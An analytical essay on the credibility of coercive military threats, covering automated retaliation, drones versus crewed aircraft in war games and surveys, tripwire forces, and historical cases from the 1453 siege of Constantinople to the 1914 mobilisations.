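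In August, E&E News' *Iran weighs allowing EU countries to clear Strait of Hormuz mines* (2026) reported that Tehran was considering letting European minesweepers clear the strait, which would give shippers and insurers assurance from a third party. Washington had not met Iran's demands by late November, and Trump said that more oil was passing through the strait than before the war. The outcome is still open and the cause of the explosions is disputed, so the case is good evidence that automation is hard to verify, but it can't yet count as a success or a failure of an automated threat.

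### Would a leader give up control?

A target will also consider whether the opposing leader would hand a decision to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz note that political leaders are often reluctant to give up control over crucial decisions, which makes claims of nuclear automation harder to believe. They add that automating conventionally armed drones is much less risky because they are far less destructive than nuclear weapons. A leader might therefore plausibly automate the defence of a border, just as Nixon was willing to lay mines that could strike individual ships without a further human decision.

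Public opinion is unlikely to rule out a limited system of this kind. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr and colleagues report a January 2026 survey in nine countries that asked respondents to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. A defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention" received the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89.

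Jungherr and colleagues found that people who reject lethal autonomy on principle were less likely to accept this system. Respondents' views of AI's benefits to society predicted their answers about four times as strongly as this objection did. The question described a defensive weapon on a battlefield, so the results are weak evidence about an automatic missile strike on another country, which would probably meet more opposition. The researchers also did not ask leaders what they would do, or ask anyone whether they would believe an enemy's claim to have installed such a system.

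Promises to keep humans in control could make such claims less believable. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Washington and Beijing have informally agreed not to automate nuclear decisions, and they propose a binding treaty among more nuclear powers, each of which would also write the commitment into its own law. A government that had signed such a treaty would break it, and perhaps its own law, by openly making an automated nuclear threat. The target might therefore suspect a bluff, or it might take the threat more seriously because the government had accepted the diplomatic damage.

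Covering conventional weapons would require a wider promise. In November 2026, Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after their talks mentioned this agreement.

Such a promise is as hard to verify as a threat, because checking either one requires an inspector to tell whether a gun is in automatic mode. Horowitz told The Economist, in a comment quoted in Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war*, that arms control on the use of autonomous weapons would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques". The wording Bessent described also doesn't specify when the human has to be involved. A government could argue that an officer who switches on an automatic border defence in the morning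 has made the decision for every shot it fires that day.

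## Does taking people out of danger make a threat weaker or stronger?

With the mines off Haiphong, no person had to decide to sink a ship, and American sailors could stay away from the ships. With remotely piloted drones, a person still decides when to fire, but from a safe distance. The pilots who flew American drones over Afghanistan, for example, sat at an air base in Nevada.

Political scientists disagree about whether taking people out of danger makes a threat weaker or stronger. Some predict that it weakens the threat, because even a state that hardly cares about a dispute might threaten force if few of its own people would be at risk. Others predict that it strengthens the threat, because the state can more easily use force and keep using it, which gives an opponent less reason to doubt the threat. Both predictions may be right, but about different stages of the same conflict.

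### The first attack and what comes after it

Suppose a target does not know how much a disputed prize is worth to the state threatening it, and thinks 1, 3, 5 and 7 points are equally likely. The state would lose 4 points in an air campaign with crewed aircraft and another 6 in a ground war. It begins each stage only if the prize is worth more than it would lose in that stage. It would therefore launch the air campaign if the prize is worth 5 or 7 points, and the ground war only if it is worth 7.

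Now suppose drones cut the cost of the air campaign to half a point. The state would then launch it whatever the prize is worth.

| | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of an air campaign** | 50% | 100% |
| **Chance of a ground war, before any attack** | 25% | 25% |
| **Chance of a ground war, once the air campaign has begun** | 50% | 25% |

If the air campaign would do the target 5 points of harm and the ground war 20, drones make the whole threat stronger, raising its expected harm from 7.5 points with crewed aircraft to 10. But once the bombing starts, the target learns something about the attacker's resolve from a crewed campaign, because a half-hearted state would not have started one. It learns nothing from a drone campaign. The expected harm from a ground war is then 10 points after a crewed campaign and only 5 after a drone campaign, so a target that can bear the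 air attacks has more reason to give in to a state that risked its pilots.

### Have American threats become less effective?

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* (2016) is mostly about the later stage. According to Sechser's review, she argues that the United States began to make war easier for itself towards the end of the Cold War by relying on volunteers instead of conscripts, hiring contractors, buying precision weapons and drones, sharing the burden with allies and borrowing to pay for wars. As a result, the targets of American threats could no longer tell from a threat whether the United States was determined or indifferent. In her case studies, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi thought the United States might "drop a few bombs and go home".

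By Pfundstein Chamberlain's count, American compellent threats also worked less often after the Cold War, in 2 of 8 cases (25 percent) compared with 6 of 11 (55 percent) during it. The sample is small, and Sechser calculates that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.198). A gap at least this large would turn up about a fifth of the time even if the underlying success rate had not changed.

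He also disputes three of the six Cold War successes. The first is a nuclear threat that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly made to China in 1953 to end the Korean War. Sechser finds no evidence that the threat reached the Chinese, who in any case conceded nothing they had not already accepted. In the second, the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean in 1970 while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. The ships were meant to deter the Soviet Union, and breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks. The third is the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, which produced an agreement almost identical to the one Hanoi had accepted in October.

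Without these three cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent, practically the same as the later rate. Sechser thinks the cases are too ambiguous to show that American threats were ever much more believable than they are now, though he does not call them clear failures.

Even a well-established fall in the success rate of threats would be hard to interpret, because a state that can use force with less risk to its own people may change which threats it makes. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, expect strong states with autonomous weapons to take up minor disputes they once left alone. Suppose a state used to make ten threats a decade, of which five worked. It now makes ten more over minor disputes, of which two work, while the original ten get the same results as before. Its success rate falls from 50 to 35 percent, although none of the original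 threats has become weaker.

Some evidence suggests that officials turn to drones more readily than to crewed aircraft. Loren DeJonge Schulman, who worked at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff under President Obama, recalls in *Weird Birds* (2018) that a civilian who proposed sending a particular fighter jet to a crisis would have raised eyebrows, while proposing a drone was "practically expected". She draws on her own experience and on interviews with advisers, mostly from one administration, and her evidence is more about using force than threatening it.

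In *Flying to Fail*, Post (2019) examined a larger sample of 210 cases of compellence, apparently the same set that Sechser and Fuhrmann used in their work on nuclear weapons. She separated the military demonstrations that accompanied the threats into those on land, at sea and in the air. Threats backed by air demonstrations were less likely to succeed than those backed by land or sea demonstrations. Post argues that moving aircraft suggests a lack of resolve because it costs less money, risks fewer lives, exposes leaders to less political embarrassment if they back down, adds little risk of a clash, and does little to change the balance of power.

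This is better support for the idea that signals are weak when they require little sacrifice, but it has a similar problem. Governments choose whether to send aircraft, ships or troops. A government that cares little about a dispute may send aircraft because they are easy to bring home, and its threat may fail because it cares little. The aircraft would have revealed its lack of resolve without causing the failure. Post's result also isn't directly about removing people. Only one of her four reasons mentions casualties, and if her cases run from 1918 to 2001, as Sechser and Fuhrmann's do, nearly all the aircraft had crews.

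Sechser suspects that American methods of war reveal too much, unlike Pfundstein Chamberlain, who thinks they reveal too little. When a government goes to great lengths to protect its soldiers, an opponent may conclude that it is afraid of losing them. In the example above, the target learned nothing from the use of drones because every kind of state would have used them. If the target instead thought that a determined state would have sent pilots to prove it was determined, the use of drones would suggest that the prize is worth only 1 or 3 points to the state, and the chance of a ground war would fall from 25 percent towards zero. Using drones would weaken the threat less if the target knew that the state had no suitable crewed aircraft.

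### Why an opponent might believe in cheap force

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks the emphasis on costly signals is out of date. In her 2014 essay *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, she argues that sending ground troops shows a willingness to start a war but not to continue one, because voters tire of casualties and opponents know it. She thinks a threat to send drones "all day long, with no risk to me" is easier to believe because it is easier to keep up. Drones are also cheaper. Zegart put the price of a Reaper drone at about $12 million, a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, and the cost of keeping one American in Afghanistan at $2.1 million a year.

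The total harm a target expects depends on how long it thinks the attacks will last. Suppose crewed aircraft would do 3 points of harm a month, but the target expects the attacker's public to lose patience after four months. It then expects 12 points of harm. If it thinks drones could stay for 20 months, it expects 20 points of harm from them, even if they do only 1 point a month.

Staying power is the first of three advantages that Zegart later claimed for armed drones. The second is the certainty of precise punishment, which she thinks can affect an opponent's psychology. In the simple model of a threat, a 90 percent chance of losing 5 points is slightly worse than a 20 percent chance of losing 20, so a small but likely punishment can matter more than a large one that the target doubts. The third is that, with drones, the coercer loses almost nothing by carrying out the threat, while the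 target may lose a great deal.

To test these ideas, Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, they were experienced officers taking classes at the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States. She concluded from the survey that high-cost threats may be less credible than scholars had assumed, and that drones may show resolve differently, by making a long campaign plausible.

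The officers are a better sample than students or the general public, since some of them may advise governments under threat. But a foreign officer at an American military college probably comes from a country on good terms with the United States, and may not see an American threat the way its targets would. The officers were also judging weapons that did not yet exist. Zegart was interested in future drones that could perform like fighter jets, because the Predators and Reapers of the time were easy to shoot down.

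Her argument applies most clearly when a state with armed drones confronts one without them, which is becoming less common. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that about 100 countries now have military drones of some kind. Zegart also expected that the more states used drones to coerce others, the more effort their opponents would put into countermeasures.

The assumption about voters is also questionable. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone et al., 2025) reports survey experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany. Telling respondents that drones reduce the physical risk to soldiers did not significantly change their support for drone strikes compared with traditional operations. If people do not favour drones for that reason, a government may find a drone war harder to sustain than Zegart supposes, at least in those countries.

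Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto took a much less favourable view of drones in counterterrorism. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) quotes their conclusion that drones do significant harm to terrorists but make it harder to communicate clear, credible threats and promises of restraint. The difficulty of promising restraint may be the most serious problem for compellence. If a drone can watch someone constantly and strike at no risk to its owner, he may doubt that the attacks will stop once he complies. The finding may apply less to coercion between states, because a government is easier to reach and can negotiate, which makes assurances easier to give. Even so, the staying power that Zegart counts as an advantage would make it harder to promise that the attacks will end.

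Sterbenz and Trager offer the most useful way of reconciling the two predictions. They argue that the more a state would lose in the war it threatens, the more it must risk to make the threat credible. Against a weak opponent, a strong state could fight the whole war with machines and lose little, so moving the machines to the border is enough. An opponent that can destroy cities would do the state terrible harm even if no soldier went near the front, so sending drones to the border shows only that the state is willing to lose some drones.

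This fits the invented example, in which drones strengthened the threat of an air campaign but not the threat of a ground war. It also explains how Pfundstein Chamberlain's two dictators could have believed the United States would launch air strikes and still refused to yield. However, Sterbenz and Trager did not test their theoretical argument on actual crises.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

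Researchers can more easily study how governments react when an opponent shoots at their drones. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) opens with these two incidents. Because they differed in many ways, Lin-Greenberg designed war games in which only the aircraft changed.

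The 28 participants all had military experience, and about half had worked with drones or air defences. Lin-Greenberg assigned them at random to seven teams, which played American military planners in a crisis over a territorial dispute between two fictional neighbours, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. A Katunian missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over Dakastan, and the wreckage landed in Katunia. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and, for the other three, an MC-12 with four people aboard, all of whom died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

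| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended military strikes** | 0 | 3 |
| **Relied on diplomacy, threats or shows of force** | 4 | 0 |
| **Planned to send forces into Katunia to recover remains or wreckage** | 1, "if easy" | 2 |

Seven games is a very small sample, but this split would be unlikely if the type of aircraft had made no difference. In that case, if three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35.

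The discussions suggest why the teams differed. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one proposed sending Katunia a bill. That player's team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". Players who had lost a crew talked about bringing the bodies home and about what Katunia would learn if it could kill Americans without consequences. They still tried to keep their strikes small. One team chose hangars to limit casualties, and another chose a single missile launcher that it could hit from Dakastani airspace.

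Lin-Greenberg checked the result with a survey experiment in which 158 American officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured. The difference therefore does not depend entirely on the pilot's death.

An earlier survey experiment had a similar result. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked members of the American public about a territorial dispute in which the other side had shot down one of their country's aircraft. If the aircraft was a drone, 23 percent were willing to shoot down the next military plane the opponent sent into the area, compared with 64 percent if it had a pilot. A separate sample of 656 people with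 more knowledge of military affairs gave very similar answers. In India, though, the difference was small and not statistically significant, and respondents were considerably more willing than Americans to retaliate for the loss of a drone. CNAS suggests that long experience of clashes with Pakistan may explain this. A coercer could therefore badly misjudge some opponents if it assumes that they will all tolerate losing drones.

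Drone incidents can also escalate in other ways. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* describes a case from February 2018, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace and then bombed the Syrian base that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli jets, and Israel responded by attacking twelve more targets. Israel, the side that destroyed the drone, did most of the escalating, so the case does not contradict Lin-Greenberg's finding about the side that loses one. The largest round of attacks followed the loss of a crewed aircraft, although both of its pilots survived.

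### Can a drone show resolve?

Restraint after losing a drone helps avoid wars, but it can also make threats less convincing. A state that flies a patrol through disputed airspace is showing that it will stand by its claim, and the patrol impresses an opponent partly because attacking it would be dangerous. Attacking a drone is less dangerous if its owner is unlikely to retaliate.

We can use the CNAS figures for a rough comparison if we treat the share of respondents willing to escalate as the chance that a government would. Suppose retaliation would do the opponent 10 points of harm, and getting rid of the patrol is worth 4 points to it. The expected harm is 2.3 points for shooting down a drone and 6.4 points for shooting down a crewed aircraft, so the opponent would shoot down the drone but not the crewed aircraft.

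Opponents do seem more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft. In the same survey, 72 percent of the American public would support shooting down a foreign drone in disputed territory, but only 45 percent would support shooting down a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg reports a similar result from another war game. According to MIT News, NATO countries followed the same pattern in 2025. They typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing.

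Russia's jets may have been the stronger signal for that reason. NATO had to either tolerate them or risk killing a Russian pilot, but it could stop the drones without that risk. But Russia could send drones repeatedly because losing them mattered so little. CNAS also found that people were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft when there was a 50% chance of losing them. Drones may therefore let a state assert a claim more often, though each flight is less impressive.

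Players who lost a drone in Lin-Greenberg's games worried more than he had expected that doing nothing would make the United States look weak. One team tried to restore the credibility of its drone patrols by putting people back in danger. It sent fighter jets to escort the next drones and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again.

Sending a drone can still put something valuable at risk. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke a stronger response once they begin to impair a state's military operations, and a country with few drones would reach that point sooner. A country that sends two of its five best drones into contested airspace may therefore be showing more resolve than one that sends two out of 500. The opponent has to know roughly how many drones the country has for this signal to work.

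Drones may make it easier for a target to comply with a compellent threat without making the threat more credible. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that a drone attack offends the target's honour less than an attack by crewed forces, and so is less likely to provoke an aggressive response. If so, the target might also find it less humiliating to give way. However, Lin-Greenberg's argument is about escalation, and whether it also applies to concessions would need to be tested separately.

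### Soldiers as a tripwire

The strongest argument for keeping people in danger comes from the tripwire force. During the Cold War the Western allies kept a garrison in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, that could not have held the city against the Soviet army. Schelling asked in *Arms and Influence* what 7,000 American troops could do there, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would be so dramatic that the United States would have to respond. Zegart likewise describes the larger American force in West Germany as troops "deployed to die" whose loss would draw the United States and its nuclear weapons into the war.

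This ties the president's hands without a machine. The president can still choose, but the soldiers are supposed to make one option politically unbearable. Sterbenz and Trager expect such forces to remain important between states that can do each other serious damage. They think risking lives will become a more powerful signal as machines make it less necessary.

Other scholars doubt that tripwires work. Dan Reiter questions whether American presidents sent troops to Europe for this purpose. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), he and Paul Poast argue more broadly that a small force may not deter because it is too weak to stop an attacker from quickly seizing what it wants. The defender would then have to decide whether to fight a much larger war to reverse the loss, and the deaths of a few soldiers might not persuade it to do so.

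Lin-Greenberg's games offer some support for this doubt, though he did not design them to study tripwires. Four deaths were enough to make every team recommend force, but the teams chose limited strikes. A tripwire works only if the deaths lead to a war that the government would otherwise avoid. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people, and the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack. Thousands of deaths in Berlin would have been more likely to lead to war. The evidence gives less reason for confidence in the contingents of a few hundred troops that governments sometimes send to worried allies.

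The loss of a machine, even an expensive one, does not seem to put as much pressure on a government to retaliate as the deaths of soldiers would. After Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that "We had nobody in the drone" and said that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack. A row of robots on a border could slow an invasion or give warning of it, and enough of them might defeat it. But if they were destroyed, the government would not have to explain to soldiers' families why it had not retaliated.

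An automated system could also replace the tripwire by launching the response itself. The garrison in Berlin was meant to make it hard for leaders to refuse to retaliate. An automated system would take that decision away from them, so the loss of the robots would matter only because it triggered the response.

### Absent people and absent decisions

None of the drones in these studies worked like that, and none chose its own targets. The Predator in Lin-Greenberg's games carried no weapons. Zegart writes about drones with pilots on the ground. Sterbenz and Trager write about autonomous weapons, but they reason mostly from low costs and the absence of soldiers, and their main example is 568 American strikes between 2002 and 2015, all by remotely piloted drones, in which no pilots died.

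The findings on lost aircraft are therefore about the effect of taking people out of the aircraft. The war games and surveys compared a drone with a crewed aircraft and left the decision to retaliate with humans in both cases. The nuclear experiments changed who would make that decision while keeping the same people in danger. Pfundstein Chamberlain's and Post's evidence does not isolate either change, because money, politics and the military balance vary along with the risk to life. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that it is still an open question what happens when drones become more autonomous.

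Removing the crew creates doubt about retaliation, and automating the decision to retaliate could remove that doubt. In the example of the disputed patrol, the opponent shot down a drone because it expected only a 23 percent chance of retaliation, and it spared a crewed aircraft because it expected a 64 percent chance. If a machine were certain to retaliate in either case, the opponent's expected loss from firing would rise to 10 points for both, and the opponent would spare the drone too. The machine would change nothing for the crewed aircraft, which was already safe.

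Researchers could test this by putting players in Katunia's position. Some would decide whether to fire on a drone and others whether to fire on a crewed aircraft, and either an American commander or an automatic system would control the response. If the reasoning is right, the automatic system should protect the drone much more than the crewed aircraft. Governments might not install such a system, though, since planners who refuse to go to war over a Predator have little reason to build a machine that would do so automatically.

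## What did gunpowder and railroads do to threats between states?

Schwartz and Horowitz compared nuclear automation with four older technologies, the earliest being gunpowder and railroads. A new technology can change a threat by increasing the harm a state can do, improving its chance of winning, reducing what it loses when it acts, or taking away its power to stop. Only the last of these resembles what the computer did in the nuclear experiments. Cannon mainly changed the chance of winning. Railroads changed that too, but in July 1914 they may also have made it harder for governments to stop.

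### Cannon against walls

In April 1453 the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II besieged Constantinople, whose land walls no army had ever broken through. His gunners knocked down sections of them with bronze cannon. The defenders filled the gaps at night with earth and timber and held out for more than seven weeks, until Ottoman troops stormed a damaged stretch on 29 May. Mehmed's army also greatly outnumbered the defenders, so the cannon were not the only reason he won.

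Charles VIII of France brought lighter guns to Italy in 1494. They travelled on horse-drawn carriages, fired iron balls and could start shooting soon after they arrived. His army stormed the small Florentine town of Fivizzano and killed much of its garrison. Florence's ruler, Piero de' Medici, then handed over several fortresses, including Sarzana, which the French had not managed to take. In February 1495 French guns breached the castle of Monte San Giovanni, on the border of the kingdom of Naples, within hours, and the troops massacred the people inside. Charles entered the city of Naples about two weeks later.

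The guns helped Charles coerce other towns because they made an assault more likely to succeed. Suppose a town's defenders lose 30 points if they surrender and 130 if the enemy storms it. They should hold out only if the chance of a successful assault is below 30 ÷ 130, or about 23 percent. They should therefore resist if old walls keep the chance at 10 percent but surrender if cannon raise it to 60 percent, even though the besieger is no crueller or more determined than before.

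Italian engineers found ways to lower the attacker's chance of success again. They built low, thick ramparts filled with earth, which absorbed cannonballs, and added angled bastions at the corners so that defenders could fire along every stretch of wall. Even improvised earthworks could work. In 1500 the Pisans dug a ditch and piled up a bank of earth behind a wall that French guns had breached, and they beat off the assault. By the late sixteenth century a well-fortified town could hold out for months. The Duke of Parma needed more than a year to take Antwerp in 1584 and 1585, mainly by blocking the river and starving the city.

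The new guns therefore strengthened threats only until defenders adapted, which took a few decades in Italy. Even during those decades the advantage was limited, because giving in to a threat could endanger a ruler at home. Piero's concessions so angered the Florentines that they drove him out in November 1494, and other rulers could see that they might lose power the same way.

### Surrender early or face a sack

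Besiegers had long followed a well-known custom that amounted to a conventional threat. A garrison that surrendered early could expect terms, and often marched out with its weapons and flags while the townspeople kept their property. If the garrison held out until the besiegers stormed the town, its soldiers had no right to mercy and the victors could plunder, traditionally for three days. Mehmed applied both parts of this custom in the same week. His troops sacked Constantinople, while the Genoese colony of Galata, across the harbour, submitted and received a charter protecting its people's lives and property.

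The custom of surrendering before an assault is older than gunpowder, but siege guns made its timing more predictable. Both sides could see the trenches approaching and the breach opening. Vauban, Louis XIV's chief military engineer, made the process so regular that he could estimate how many days a typical fortress would last. Eighteenth-century garrisons commonly surrendered once there was a usable breach. The Duke of Wellington later attributed this to the understanding that defenders who waited for the assault had no claim to mercy.

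A general also had limited power to prevent a sack. Troops who had just fought their way through a breach were often unpaid, drunk or angry about the friends they had lost. When British soldiers stormed Badajoz in April 1812, they plundered the Spanish city for days, although Spain was Britain's ally. So the threat of a sack was believable even when the general was humane and had nothing to gain from one.

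This is the closest siege warfare came to an automated threat, but only what happened after the assault was automatic. The general still had to order the assault, and he had good reason to hesitate. Wellington's army had more than 4,000 men killed or wounded taking Badajoz. A garrison that doubted the threat was more likely to doubt that the besieger would accept such losses than that his soldiers would loot. A machine that launched the assault on a set day could have removed that doubt, but guaranteeing the looting would have added little to the threat.

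When a commander can't control his soldiers, his promises also become less believable, as Oliver Cromwell's 1649 campaign in Ireland suggests. After Drogheda refused to surrender, his troops stormed it and killed most of the garrison and many others. Cromwell argued that this would save lives later by frightening other towns, and the garrisons of Dundalk and Trim did abandon their posts. But a month later, his soldiers broke into Wexford and sacked it while its leaders were still negotiating. New Ross surrendered on terms soon afterwards, but Waterford held out, and in 1650 the defenders of Clonmel killed well over a thousand of his men. This violence may have persuaded some towns to surrender and convinced others that negotiating was unsafe.

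### Perry in Edo Bay

Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived at the mouth of Edo Bay, now Tokyo Bay, on 8 July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers. For two centuries Japan's rulers had allowed Westerners to trade only through a small Dutch post at Nagasaki. Perry refused to go there. He insisted that senior officials accept a letter from President Millard Fillmore, and he sent armed boats to survey the bay toward the capital. After nine days he left, promising to come back in the spring with a larger force.

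Perry returned to Japan in February 1854 with about twice as many ships. On 31 March the two countries signed a treaty that opened the ports of Shimoda and Hakodate to American ships in need of supplies, promised good treatment for shipwrecked sailors and allowed the United States to post a consul.

This was compellence, and it worked without a battle. Steam and shell-firing guns increased the harm Perry could threaten and reduced what he would lose by acting. His steamers could enter the bay against the wind, and their guns were better than those of the Japanese shore batteries. Edo was largely built of wood and depended on coastal shipping for much of its food. But Perry's orders allowed him to use force only in self-defence, so attacking the Japanese for refusing to deal with him would have meant disobeying his government. The Japanese did not know this, and Perry could rely on their uncertainty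 about whether he would attack. A machine that was certain to attack if they refused would have taken away his option of sailing home.

The guns were only one of several causes. Japanese officials knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and the Dutch king had written to them in 1844 to recommend opening the country. A Russian squadron also reached Nagasaki in August 1853 with similar demands. The shogun, Japan's military ruler, died that summer, and his chief minister, Abe Masahiro, asked the regional lords for advice. Many disliked the American demands, but many also thought Japan was not ready for war.

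An earlier American mission failed in 1846, when Commodore James Biddle arrived with two sailing ships and the Japanese sent him away. The comparison suggests that Perry's larger force mattered, but the missions also differed in other ways. Biddle had instructions not to press the issue, and Perry was far more stubborn.

The size of the demand mattered as well. Japan had already agreed in 1842 to supply foreign ships in distress, and the 1854 treaty did not give Americans a general right to trade. They gained that right in 1858 through the diplomat Townsend Harris, who had no significant fleet. He argued that the British and French, who were then fighting China, would soon arrive and demand more. Perry's guns probably determined when Japan began to open and to whom, but Harris won the larger concession by citing the threat from other countries.

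### Moving an army by timetable

Railroads affected an army's chance of winning because they determined how soon it could fight. The continental powers of 1914 kept only part of their armies in uniform. On mobilisation, reservists reported to depots, collected weapons and boarded trains for the frontier, and an army could multiply its strength in about two weeks. German planners calculated that they would need 20,800 trains, according to paulham's newsletter *War by train timetable*.

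The planners had to assign a route, a time and an engine to every train, and to bring the empty wagons back for the next load. In August 1914 trains crossed the Rhine bridge at Cologne about every ten minutes for more than two weeks. If a government sent part of the army somewhere else, engines and wagons would end up in the wrong places, and later units would have no transport. Russian generals opposed mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone for this reason. They told the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that they could not carry out a general mobilisation once a partial one had begun.

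The difficulty was real, but generals also had reasons to exaggerate it. Van Evera (1984) points out in *The Cult of the Offensive* that officers prepared the plans they thought wise to use and left out those they considered dangerous. Russian officers expected Germany to join any war against Austria-Hungary, so they saw a partial mobilisation as a trap, and having a plan for one would have made it easier for civilians to order it. In 1913, the German General Staff stopped updating its plan for deploying mainly to the east. Much of the rigidity of 1914 therefore came from choices made in peacetime.

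Van Evera traces these choices to what he calls the cult of the offensive, a belief across Europe that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. He thinks the reverse was true, because machine guns, barbed wire and the railroads themselves had strengthened defenders. But leaders acted on their belief in the offensive. General Joseph Joffre told the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Van Evera estimates that a government could gain a lead of only about two to four days by mobilising first.

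### From 24 July to 4 August 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German support, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. Russia regarded Serbia as a client, and France was Russia's ally. Van Evera details the timing of the mobilisations, while Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues pay more attention to Russia's early preparations in *New Light on 1914?* (2017).

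| Date | What governments did | What others knew |
|---|---|---|
| **24–25 July** | Russia decided to stand by Serbia and began preparing to mobilise | Russia tried to hide this, but reports reached Berlin on 26 July |
| **28 July** | Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia | Public |
| **29 July** | Russia ordered partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only; Britain warned Germany that it would probably join a continental war | Russia told Berlin and Vienna |
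| **30 July** | At about 3 a.m. the German chancellor pressed Austria-Hungary to negotiate; at 6 p.m. Russia ordered general mobilisation | Russia hoped to keep the general mobilisation secret |
| **31 July** | Germany confirmed the Russian order at 11:45 a.m., began its own preparations at 1 p.m. and gave Russia 12 hours to stop | Germany did not say that its own mobilisation would mean war |
| **1 August** | Germany mobilised, declared war on Russia and sent troops into Luxembourg | Germany kept its plan to seize Liège secret |
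| **4 August** | German troops invaded Belgium, and Britain declared war | Public |

Russia could mobilise and then wait, but the German plan made attack part of mobilisation. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and could assemble its army faster than Russia could, so it planned to defeat France within weeks and then turn east. Every day of Russian preparation reduced the time Germany had to defeat France. The route into France ran through Belgium, past the fortified city of Liège and its railway junction. German troops had to capture the bridges and tunnels there before the Belgians could destroy them, so special units were to attack as soon as mobilisation began.

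Russia's own military preparations made the German ultimatum harder to obey. Tsar Nicholas II had already told the Kaiser that stopping them was technically impossible, though he promised that his troops would not attack while talks continued. The offer was reasonable for Russia, which could hold a mobilised army at the border for weeks, but useless to Germany, whose plan depended on striking before that army was ready. A compellent threat can fail because the target cannot comply in time, and this is more likely when both sides have rigid military plans.

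### Did the timetables take over?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the best-known version of the view that leaders lost control. He wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). In *War by Time-Table*, he also drew a lesson for the nuclear age: "The deterrent failed to deter". Barbara Tuchman told a similar story in *The Guns of August*. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls her interpretation mistaken but credits it with considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

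Van Evera accepts part of this view. He thinks the plans constrained statesmen so much because everyone believed that improvising would be fatal. But he also thinks historians overstate the importance of Russia's all-or-nothing plan, because Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew of the general one. In his account, neither Russian ministers nor the British fully realised that German mobilisation meant war, and the British might otherwise have tried harder to restrain Russia.

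Trachtenberg thinks leaders understood the danger and accepted it. Russia tried to conceal its early measures, and would have had no reason to if it had thought them harmless. Its ministers knew that Germany was counting on a head start and could not let Russia prepare indefinitely. The Russian general in charge of mobilisation later wrote that the war was already decided after the meeting of 24 July, though Trachtenberg finds this too extreme. Hamilton and Herwig, in *War Planning 1914*, likewise attribute the war to decisions that small groups of leaders made after weighing the threats they saw.

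These accounts disagree less than they seem to. A minister can know that mobilising is very dangerous without knowing that it leaves no time for diplomacy. Trachtenberg himself largely agrees that Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that might have succeeded, but he objects that they had become serious only because war was close. The military preparations that ended the chance of a settlement had also created the pressure to reach one.

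If Taylor and Van Evera are right, Germany's rigid plan may have failed as a threat because Russia misunderstood it. Suppose protecting Serbia is worth 60 points to Russia and a war with Germany would do it 100 points of harm. If mobilising is certain to bring war, Russia should hold back. But if its ministers believe Germany can mobilise and keep negotiating, they may put the chance of war at 50 percent. The expected harm is then only 50 points, so they mobilise and get a war they would have avoided if they had understood the German plan.

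Suppose, as Trachtenberg does, that Russia understood the danger. If its ministers also thought Germany was 80 percent likely to fight whatever they did, holding back would lower the expected harm by only 20 points, much less than Serbia was worth to them. A war that began before Russia was ready would also have been worse. General Nikolai Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, later said that "war was inevitable, not only against Austria, but also against Germany". On this reading, greater certainty about the German response would not have helped, because Russia had little reason to think that holding back would avoid war.

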